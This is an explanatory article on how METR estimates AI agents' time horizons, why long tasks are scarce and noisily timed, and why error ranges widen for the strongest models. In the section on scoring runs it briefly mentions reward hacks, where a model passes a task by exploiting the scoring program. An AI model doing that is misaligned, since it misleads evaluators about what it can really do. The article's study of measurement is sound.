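# The shortage of long tasks and the upper limit of AI time horizon estimates

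## What is a time horizon, and how is it estimated?

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates, mostly for software work.

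Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They credit Richard Ngo with first proposing, in 2023, to rate AI systems by the length of task they can handle. They wanted a single scale that could compare very weak and very strong systems. Ordinary benchmarks can't do this for long, because new models soon get nearly everything right, and scores on an old benchmark have no clear relation to scores on its replacement. On the new scale, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes.

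The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, though people often take a 12-hour horizon to mean that an agent can work unaided for 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the current estimates, notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. A task that takes a human two hours counts as a two-hour task even if an agent finishes it in twenty minutes.

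### The tasks and the people who time them

METR's current estimates use TH1.1, a suite of 228 tasks from three sources. METR (2026) released it in January as an expansion of the original 170-task suite, TH1.

SWAA, short for "software atomic actions", supplies 66 tasks, each a single step that takes a person between 1 and 30 seconds. One task is to pick, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password. Others are to decide which team should look into an alert, fill in one missing word of code, or do simple arithmetic.

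Most of the suite, 157 tasks, comes from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. The agent gets written instructions, a command line and usually some starting code or data. A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and a nine-minute task is to find a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In a task of just under an hour, the agent writes a script to convert data from one format to another and must infer the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics processor so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times as fast.

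The last five tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine learning research, and METR rates each at eight hours. In one, the agent receives a language model whose embeddings (the table of numbers that represents its vocabulary) are in the wrong order, and must recover as much of the model's original performance as it can.

Each task is meant to be a coherent piece of work. METR explains that solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could share the problems and finish in an hour. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. So someone has to write the long tasks, because METR can't make them by stringing short ones together.

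METR measures how long a task is by paying people to do it and timing them. A timed attempt by a hired expert is called a baseline, and Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totalling 2,529 hours of work. The experts were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. For HCAST, they worked in the same environment as the AI agents, with screen and audio recording to catch cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other people. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because a few seconds of fumbling with the set-up would make up most of the time recorded for a two-second task.

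The task length is then the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another eight, the length is four hours, where the ordinary average would be five. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicted AI success better. Where no usable baseline exists, METR estimates the length. In RE-Bench, experts had a fixed eight hours to score as high as possible, so their scores vary instead of their times.

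Task lengths exclude failed attempts, partly because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI agent, such as boredom or a pay scheme that made it worthwhile to give up and move on. Kwa and colleagues think this exclusion makes the lengths too short, especially for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. On the other hand, the lengths are much longer than they would be for someone who already knew the project, because the hired experts start each task without that knowledge, as a new recruit or freelancer would. In a small test on real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take two hours for a capable person who is new to the project.

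### From runs to a curve

An AI model can't do these tasks without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model on each task in the suite several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, while the method notes on METR's page now list six. Each run has a time limit and a limit on how much text the model may process. Reviewers then look for reward hacks, runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct the scores.

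Every run counts as either a pass or a fail. SWAA tasks are naturally scored this way. Some HCAST tasks produce a graded score, and the pass mark for those is the target that the human experts also had to reach. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

That leaves, for each agent, a list of tasks with a length and a success rate. Success falls as length rises, and fairly regularly: in the data of Kwa and colleagues the logarithm of task length accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates. METR fits a curve to this pattern, separately for each AI model:

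success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the predicted probability of success is σ(0) = 1/2. Psychologists use a similar curve to score exams, but they estimate a question's difficulty from people's answers, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people to complete.

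The formula is easier to grasp in terms of odds. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β. With a slope of 1, a task twice as long has half the odds. With a slope of 0.6, doubling the length takes away only about a third of them. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.5, the bracketed term is 1, so the 50% horizon is h. For p = 0.8, the bracketed term is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

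For example, in a March 2026 post on the assumptions behind its estimates, METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Other figures in the post imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a little under a tenth of the 50% horizon. Setting (1/4)^(1/β) equal to that ratio gives a 1/β of about 1.7, so the slope β is about 0.6. The 50% horizon and the slope determine the whole curve. Predicted success is about 98% on a one-minute task, a little over 80% on a one-hour task, 50% at 12 hours and still about 40% at 24 hours. It does not fall to 20% until around 120 hours.

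This curve is shallow: Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is ten times shorter than its 50% horizon, compared with four to six times shorter for the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. METR thinks the logistic shape itself tends to make the fit too shallow. On the fitted curve, Opus 4.6 fails nearly one in five one-hour tasks and completes a fair number of tasks twice as long as its horizon. The horizon therefore isn't the longest task a model can do, although *METR Time Horizons*, a summary page by the research group Epoch AI, loosely describes it that way before giving the correct method.

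A model does not have a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the "50%" came from differences between tasks of similar length, so the estimate depends a good deal on which tasks are in the suite.

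### Families, weights and error ranges

Many tasks in the suite are similar. For example, one group consists of building crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can build a small one has a better than average chance of building a larger one. METR calls such a group a task family. TH1.1 has around 80 families, with between 1 and 20 tasks each. If every task counted equally, a few big families would have too much influence on the result.

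METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting it as sixteen and counting it as one. A computer then searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. METR found in its March post that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%, so the choice of weights doesn't matter much.

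The error range comes from a procedure called the bootstrap, which estimates how different the horizon might have been with another set of tasks of the same general kind. METR has only one set, so a computer resamples from it. The computer draws task families at random, returning each to the pool after it is drawn, so some appear two or three times and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks inside each family and then with the runs of each task. Then it refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The bootstrap interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

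The interval is wide if the horizon depends heavily on a few tasks, because some draws omit those tasks and others repeat them. But the bootstrap can only redraw tasks already in the suite, so if the suite has no 50-hour tasks, none of the 10,000 redrawn suites has any either.

### Why a suite needs tasks that models fail

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. The successes give a lower bound on the horizon and the failures an upper bound.

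An invented example shows what happens without failures. In it, the longest tasks in a suite are ten tasks of 30 hours, the slope is 1, and an agent attempts each task once and passes all ten. If its horizon were 40 hours, it would have a 57% chance of passing each task and less than a one in 200 chance of passing all ten. The chance of passing all ten is nearly one half with a horizon of 400 hours and above 90% with 4,000 hours. The fit keeps improving as the horizon grows, so no finite horizon fits best. If the agent instead fails one of the ten, the best fit for these tasks is a horizon of 270 hours. The estimate is finite only because of that single failure, which would be unlikely if the horizon were much longer.

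METR first ran into this problem with short tasks. The shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, which is far too long for measuring a model with a 2-second horizon. If GPT-2 fails every task in a suite, we learn only that its horizon is short. Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks to fill the gap, which required little expert time because a one-second task takes an expert one second.

The corresponding limit at the long end is the suite's ceiling. Above this task length, the suite has too few tasks that a model fails to put an upper bound on the model's horizon. When METR released TH1.1, it acknowledged that the suite had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models' abilities and said that it was working on "raising the ceiling". The problem was still apparent in November, when METR published a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities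 are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The highest time horizon a suite can measure reliably can be well below the length of its longest task, because one or two very long tasks are too few to constrain an estimate. TH1.1 has tasks of more than 20 hours, but METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with it.

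## How many long tasks are there, and how well are their lengths known?

METR calls a task long if a skilled human needs at least 8 hours for it. TH1.1 has 31 such tasks out of 228, and its predecessor had 14. Only five tasks in TH1.1 take 16 hours or more, which helps explain METR's warning about time horizon estimates above that length. None takes more than 30 hours.

| | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
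|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Long tasks (8 hours or more) | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with a measured length | 6 | 5 |
| Long tasks with an estimated length | 8 | 26 |

METR added 73 tasks and removed 15 to get from the first column to the second. All the added tasks came from HCAST and had been left out of the 2025 paper, but later passed METR's quality checks. Most of the removed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. METR had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old. Tasks well beyond 30 hours first appeared in TH2, the suite of November 2026.

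Even so, the extra tasks helped. The upper end of the error range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the best estimate with TH1 to 2.3 times with TH1.1.

The lower half of the table shows that the number of long tasks more than doubled, but the number with a baseline fell by one, so the whole net increase consists of tasks whose lengths are estimates. Five of the 31 long tasks are the RE-Bench problems, whose eight hours are a time limit, not a measured finishing time.

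Estimated lengths are much rarer among tasks under 8 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that 29% of all 228 tasks, or about 66, have lengths estimated by an expert rather than measured. If 26 of those are long tasks, about 40 are shorter ones. That is roughly one in five tasks under 8 hours, compared with five in six of the long tasks. The long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models, therefore have the least certain lengths.

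### Where the estimated lengths come from

A task can lack a baseline because nobody attempted it or because everyone who tried failed. Both are more likely for long tasks, because a 20-hour attempt is expensive and people fail long tasks more often. When a task has no baseline, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes after consulting an expert. For some tasks, METR uses the time that someone took on a test run during quality checks.

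*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that the contributor supplied in an easy and a hard version. METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one, so at least one of those lengths must be wrong. Both versions count as long tasks, and a model that passes only the easy one gets credit for the longer task.

METR sometimes revises its task lengths. When it moved from TH1 to TH1.1, it changed the human time of 26 of the tasks it kept, or about one in six. For half of those 26, it also changed the task itself.

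### How far off a length can be

In its March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, METR tried to measure these errors. For baselines, it compared the times of different people who had completed the same task. It assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, with the same spread for short and long tasks, and found that this fit the data reasonably well. For estimates, it compared researchers' guesses of task lengths with baselines completed later for the same tasks.

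About 80% of single baselines (one person's time on a task) fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4. For a task that truly takes 8 hours, those ranges are 2 hours 40 minutes to 24 hours for a baseline and 2 to 32 hours for an estimate.

Averaging several successful baselines gives a more precise estimate of a task's length. METR models the natural logarithm of a single baseline as having a standard deviation of 0.78, which shrinks to 0.78/√n for the geometric mean of n successful attempts. With four successes, 80% of the averages would fall within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length. Nguyen and Fithian say that a task typically had around four attempts, but not all of them succeeded, and a long task may have only one or two successes. When a task's length is estimated rather than measured with baselines, the logarithm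 has a standard deviation of 1.05, which averaging does not reduce.

The factor of 4 may be too optimistic for the long tasks. METR could check estimates only for tasks that somebody later completed, which excludes most of the long ones. A researcher who accurately estimates a two-hour task that people can complete may be less accurate on a 20-hour task that everyone who tried it failed. The method also measures only how much people differ from one another, so it can't detect an error they all share, such as every contractor being slower than a real expert.

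METR's published error ranges do not include uncertainty in task lengths. The fitted curve treats each length as exactly known, and the bootstrap redraws tasks without changing their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, included the uncertainty in human times and found that the error ranges for horizons widened by 14%. The increase is small for such noisy lengths because random errors in many tasks partly cancel and the error ranges were already wide. However, the width of an error range does not show whether its centre is correct, and the centre may be wrong for the strongest models.

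### Why the longest lengths are probably too high

Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that truly take 8 hours and 4 that truly take 24 hours, and a researcher estimates their lengths with errors of the size METR found, equally likely to be too high or too low. About 15% of the 8-hour tasks (six) and half of the 24-hour tasks (two) will get estimates of 24 hours or more. Of the eight tasks estimated at 24 hours or more, six will really be 8-hour tasks.

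The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever people select extreme values from noisy data. Very long tasks are rare, so a task at the top of the list is more likely to be a shorter task with an inflated estimate than one that really takes that long. METR thinks the length estimates for most of the longest tasks in its suite are probably too high.

Errors in the estimated task lengths raise the horizons of the strongest models. If a model passes a task that METR lists at 24 hours but that really takes 8, it gets credit for a 24-hour task. For a weaker model with a horizon of an hour, such errors roughly balance out, because some tasks around its horizon are listed as too long and others as too short. They don't balance at the top of the suite, because there are no 60-hour tasks that could have been mistakenly listed at 24 hours.

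Noise in the listed lengths also flattens the curve of success against task length. The tasks that METR lists at 4 hours are a mixture of 2-hour, 4-hour and 10-hour tasks, and so are those listed at 8 hours, in somewhat different proportions. Success therefore falls more slowly with listed length than with true length. A strong model passes most of the suite, so its curve is still above 50% for most of the available tasks, and flattening the curve makes the 50% horizon longer. The 80% horizon gets shorter, because when a model fails a long task that is listed as short, the fit lowers its estimated success rate on short tasks.

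### Two attempts to correct for the noise

The simpler of the two corrections METR tried sets every task length above 8 hours to exactly 8 hours and fits the curves again. METR chose 8 hours because it has good reason to believe that several tasks take at least that long. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%, and those of older models by less. A drop of that size would lower the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to between 10 and 11 hours.

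A model can have a 10-hour horizon on a suite with no task longer than 8 hours when it passes more than half of the 8-hour tasks, because the fitted curve then reaches 50% somewhere beyond them. METR takes some reassurance from this, since the cap should have brought the high horizons below 8 hours if a few wildly exaggerated lengths had produced them. That seems right, but shortening the longest tasks would lower the horizons somewhat even if every length had been correct, so part of the 10–15% drop may not correct any error. The cap also leaves errors below 8 hours in place, such as a 2-hour task that METR lists at 6 hours.

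METR's second correction is a statistical technique called SIMEX, for "simulate and extrapolate". METR can't take the noise out of its lengths, but it can add more and see how the horizon responds. It multiplied the lengths by random factors, leaving out the tiny SWAA tasks, and fitted the curve again. It did this on 200 altered copies of the data for each amount of added noise. It then described the average result with a simple formula:

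horizon with added noise = h × e^(kλ)

Here h is the horizon calculated from the original lengths, λ is the amount of added noise, and k measures how strongly the horizon responds to it. At λ = 1, the simulation has added as much noise as METR thinks the data already contain. The last step extrapolates the formula to λ = −1, which represents data with no noise and gives a horizon of h × e^(−k).

The corrected 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% less than the original estimate. This implies that k is about 0.45, so adding the existing amount of noise a second time raised the horizon by about 57% on average. The correction did not substantially change the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5, as expected if the problem lies with the longest tasks in the suite. It raised the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

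METR also tried the correction with other kinds of curve, and four versions gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. One of them required all models to share the same slope. Its uncorrected horizon was already lower, and the correction reduced it by only 6%. This suggests that noise inflates the standard estimate mainly by flattening the slope, since the effect nearly disappears when a single model's slope can't change on its own.

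The figure of 7 hours 38 minutes is much less certain than it looks. It comes from extending a trend into a region where no data can exist and the trend may not continue. At λ = 1, the middle 95% of simulation results ranged from no change in the horizon to a 150% increase. The result also depends on METR's figures for the size of the noise, which METR could hardly check on long tasks. METR says the right correction to the 50% horizons of frontier models could be anything from nothing to a 60% reduction, so the direction of the error is much better supported than its size.

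### What failed attempts say about length

Both corrections shorten the horizons of the strongest models. A January note by one of the method's main authors, published by METR (2026), implies that counting failed baselines would lengthen them. According to the note, task lengths would go up if METR treated a failed eight-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than eight hours.

The standard tool for this is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that these patients outlived the trial, and dropping them from the data would make the treatment look worse than it was.

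Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in 6 hours, and the others give up after 8 and 10 hours. METR's rule uses only successful attempts, so it gives a length of 6 hours. Survival analysis estimates the length that best fits all three attempts. If people's times vary as much as METR found, that estimate is about 13 hours, roughly double METR's figure.

METR's defence, that people often gave up out of boredom or because of the pay scheme, is weaker than it appears. Someone who got bored after six hours still hadn't finished by then, and survival analysis works best when people stop for reasons unrelated to how long the task would take them. The defence is stronger for people who weren't really trying, or who handed in a wrong answer after an hour because they had misread the instructions, since their times don't show that a competent person would need longer. *Is METR Underestimating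 LLM Time Horizons?* argues for making more use of the human failures, though for a different purpose. It compares AI agents' success rates with the baseliners' and holds that even this imperfect comparison reflects progress towards human-level ability better than a fixed 50% target does.

In the November reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. This is one person's blog post, with code written almost entirely by AI, and no other group has confirmed the figure. METR's January note also predicted an increase, though.

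### Why the corrections pull in opposite directions

SIMEX lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third, while counting failed attempts raises horizons by a similar proportion. The two results are compatible because they correct different errors. SIMEX corrects for random errors, which are as likely to make a length too long as too short. These errors raise the horizon because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths were overestimated. Leaving out failed attempts drops people who were slow or got stuck from the average, which consistently makes lengths too short for tasks that some people failed.

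Random error and failed attempts also affect partly different tasks. Random error is largest for tasks whose lengths were estimated, which make up most of the long ones. Failed attempts matter for tasks that people tried, including those that only some of them completed.

Multiplying the two corrections would put Opus 4.6 between about 10 and 11 hours, not far below METR's original 12. This does not show that the errors cancel, because METR left failed attempts out of its noise model and the size of the noise correction is close to a guess. If failed attempts changed the lengths of the longest tasks, they would also change which lengths look extreme, so both effects need to be estimated in a single model.

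The largest effect in the reanalysis comes from a third kind of error, in which all the lengths are wrong in the same direction. If they are off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons move up or down by a factor of 2.3, which puts Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours. This follows almost directly from the formula for the curve, which depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the task length, so multiplying every length by 2.3 also multiplies the best-fitting horizon by 2.3. The calculation shows what an error of that size would do, but not that METR has made one.

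Part of the apparent shared error in task lengths comes from the choice of whose time to count. METR timed newcomers to each project, not people who already knew it. According to the January note, top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people METR hired, and using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make the lengths about 25% longer. None of these choices is simply wrong, but METR's horizons are too long for comparing an AI model with an experienced engineer on familiar code.

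An error that all tasks share shifts every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves doubling times unchanged, but an error that grows with task length can distort them. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger baseliners, which the public data can't test. Their times would make the hard tasks look shorter than they would be for the people who did the easy ones, so the strongest models' horizons would be underestimated. The January note reports a broader version of this worry from Tom Cunningham of METR. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if the estimates of their lengths are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

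## Why does uncertainty grow as a model nears the longest tasks?

METR's error ranges get wider as models improve, mostly on the upper side. The table shows this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the strongest model METR had tested when it introduced the method in March 2025), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The figures come from the comparison METR published with TH1.1 in January 2026. On 3 March, METR corrected a fitting mistake, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

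| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 (March 2025) | 56 min | 28 min to 1 h 34 min | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.1 (January 2026) | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | TH1 (March 2025) | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 (January 2026) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
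| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 (March 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 (January 2026) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |

With TH1.1, the lower limit is a little over half the estimate for all three models, but the upper limit is further above the estimate for stronger models. With TH1, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was more than four times the estimate, and the interval ran from under two hours to more than two and a half working days.

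### What five long tasks can settle

Suppose a suite has five unrelated 20-hour tasks and a model passes three of them. The observed success rate is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 14.7% to 94.7%. At the low end, the model would still pass three or more tasks 2.5% of the time, and at the high end it would pass three or fewer 2.5% of the time.

Rearranging the formula for the success curve turns a success rate p on tasks of length t into a horizon:

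h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, a 60% success rate on 20-hour tasks implies a horizon of 39 hours. The lower end of the range implies about 1 hour, and the upper end about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. The horizon range is this wide partly because the slope is shallow. With a slope of 1, the same five results would give a range of about 3 to 360 hours.

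Running the model several times on each task reduces uncertainty less than testing it on more tasks would. If eight runs per task counted as eight separate tasks, 24 passes in 40 runs would narrow the range to between 13 and 126 hours. But runs of the same task tend to turn out alike, as they did for GPT-5, which always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption that runs are independent "certainly wrong", though they add that this doesn't necessarily make the fitted curves wrong. Repeated runs show how reliably a model does one particular task, but little about how it would do on a different 20-hour task.

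### What the shorter tasks add

Suppose the invented suite also has twenty unrelated 2-hour tasks, and the model passes 17 of them. If the slope is still 0.6, the best estimate of the horizon is 37 hours and the 95% range shrinks to roughly 8 to 240 hours.

The model failed three of the 20 two-hour tasks. This rules out a horizon of 1 hour, because a model with that horizon would pass only about 8 of them. It also counts against a horizon of 2,500 hours, because a model with that horizon should fail only about one two-hour task in 70.

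However, this argument against very long horizons works only if we know the slope. If the slope can vary, the lower limit only drops from 8 hours to 6, but there is no longer an upper limit. The model passed 20 of its 25 tasks, so one possible curve is a nearly flat line at 80%, on which task length hardly matters. The observed results are about half as probable under that line as under the best-fitting curve, which is far too small a difference to reject it, and a flat line at 80% never falls to 50%.

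METR estimates the slope separately for each model. It gets a finite upper limit because it has far more tasks than this example, and the short ones restrict how flat the curve can be. So when a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, the upper limit depends heavily on much shorter tasks, and on the assumption that one formula describes success on tasks of all lengths.

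Even with a known slope, the results constrain a model's horizon more tightly from below than from above. In the invented suite, a model with a 40-hour horizon should pass about 20 tasks. Halving the horizon three times, to 20, 10 and 5 hours, would lower the expected number of passes by 1.7, then 2.0, then 2.3. Doubling the horizon three times, to 80, 160 and 320 hours, would raise it by only 1.3, then 1.0, then 0.8. A model that already passes most of the suite has few failures left to fix, so an 80-hour model and a 160-hour model get almost the same score.

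The estimate is less uncertain for a model whose time horizon falls in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and TH1 contained plenty of longer tasks that it failed. If its horizon had been four hours, it would have passed many of them.

### Did more long tasks help?

The obvious way to reduce this uncertainty is to add more long tasks. When METR more than doubled their number in TH1.1, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 dropped from 21 hours to 12, although the estimate itself went up by half an hour.

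At the same time, METR changed its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The new software doesn't explain the narrower interval, which appeared only when the tasks changed. When METR ran the old TH1 tasks on Inspect, it estimated a horizon of 4 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.5, with an upper limit of 20 hours 58 minutes, or 4.7 times the estimate.

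The weaker models gained much less, as expected if the shortage of long tasks mattered only for the strongest models. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed about the same. GPT-5's upper limit moved slightly further from its estimate, probably because the estimate rose by 55%, which brought it closer to the longest tasks.

The improvement for Opus 4.5 is somewhat overstated, because the intervals ignore uncertainty in the estimated lengths of the long tasks. It also did not last long. On 20 February, less than a month after releasing TH1.1, METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon more than twice as long as that of Opus 4.5. By March, METR was warning that the fit for Opus 4.6 was constrained less by the data and influenced more by modelling assumptions than the fits for other models.

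### How far a few tasks can move an estimate

When a model nears the longest tasks in a suite, one more or one fewer pass changes the estimate a lot. In the invented example, if the model had passed four of the 20-hour tasks instead of three, the best estimate would rise from 37 hours to 60. If it had passed only two, the estimate would fall to about 24 hours.

The instructions and solutions for 34 of METR's 228 tasks are public: one SWAA task, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. A model could have seen these in training, so METR refitted the curves using only the private tasks. For most models the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

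Almost all of this drop comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had room to improve on four of the five RE-Bench tasks, where its success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. Opus 4.6 scored 100% on three of them and 86% on the fourth. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve predicts 56% success on 8-hour tasks, or a little over two passes in four, but Opus 4.6 averaged nearly four. In effect, fewer than two extra passes account for most of a difference of almost five hours.

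The scores don't seem to come from cheating. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. In these tasks, a model tries to get the highest score it can, and Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at that kind of work in other tests. METR therefore sees the gap as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

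Keeping the RE-Bench tasks seems right, because leaving out tasks on which a model does unusually well would bias the estimate. But the 12-hour figure depends heavily on the model's skill at one type of problem, and a suite built without RE-Bench would have been just as justified and given a much shorter horizon. When METR combined the private-only data with its correction for noisy task lengths, it got 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original estimate.

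*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, had already made a similar complaint about TH1. During 2025 the strongest models had horizons between 1 and 4 hours, and TH1 had only 14 tasks in that range, separate from its 14 long tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed around 60% of the tasks between 1 and 2 hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The post attributes this to the six tasks between 2 and 4 hours, mostly cybersecurity contests. The model failed all six, which lowered the whole curve.

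The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity, since the same skills can do harm. If so, the horizon partly reflected a decision about what to teach the model. A company could also lengthen its models' horizons by training them on cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems, because the published descriptions of HCAST reveal the tasks' topics. Solving one or two more of these tasks would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

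The post doesn't say that any company does this on purpose, and it notes that companies have other reasons to train models in these skills. But intent hardly matters for the measurement. RE-Bench had a large effect on Opus 4.6's time horizon estimate, even though there is no evidence that Anthropic was aiming at METR's chart.

Instead of fitting a logistic curve, one reader of the post estimated the success rate at each length from tasks of similar length, and kept every length at which they could not rule out a 50% success rate as a possible horizon. The overall trend looked much the same, but the intervals were somewhat wider. The reader attributed the extra width to using only tasks near the horizon, whereas the logistic curve also uses tasks far from the horizon to help locate it. The same effect appeared in the invented suite, where the five long tasks on their own gave very little information.

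A researcher who co-wrote the original paper replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were near the top of his list of reasons why people misread time horizons. In that list, which METR published as a note in January, he wrote that "Time horizon is not precise" and that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Error ranges had historically been about a factor of two in each direction, but they grew for Opus 4.5 as the suite began to run out of difficult tasks.

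Comparisons between models are a little more certain than estimates of each model's horizon, according to the note. The same tasks tend to be hard for different models, so an unusually difficult suite lowers all their estimated horizons. Two models can therefore have overlapping intervals even when one is clearly better. But the author sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

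### What the bootstrap cannot show

In the earlier example, the model passed three of the five 20-hour tasks. When the bootstrap redraws five tasks from these with replacement, there is an 8% chance (3/5 to the fifth power) that it draws only tasks the model passed. A 95% interval cuts off only the top 2.5% of redraws, so its upper limit will usually come from a redraw in which the model fails no 20-hour tasks. In that case, only the shorter tasks and the shape of the curve limit the horizon estimate.

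If the model passes all five 20-hour tasks, every bootstrap redraw also contains five passes, as if success on tasks of that length were certain. The exact 95% range for the success rate would still go down to 48%. The bootstrap can therefore understate the uncertainty about long tasks once the suite has none that the model fails.

The interval also covers only the kind of work that METR sampled. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a distribution of tasks, the wider pool from which the suite is supposed to be a random sample. The bootstrap estimates how much the horizon might change with another sample from the same pool. Because that pool has to resemble the suite, the interval for Opus 4.6 would be the same whether the model could do nine out of ten 50-hour tasks or none.

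Longer work may also be different in kind. The January note points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. Resampling the existing tasks can't show how well a model would handle working with others.

METR changed its sample of tasks between TH1 and TH1.1, which allows a rough check on the intervals. METR lists both estimates for seven models, and for six of them the new horizon fell inside the old interval. The exception was the November 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below the old lower limit of 4 minutes.

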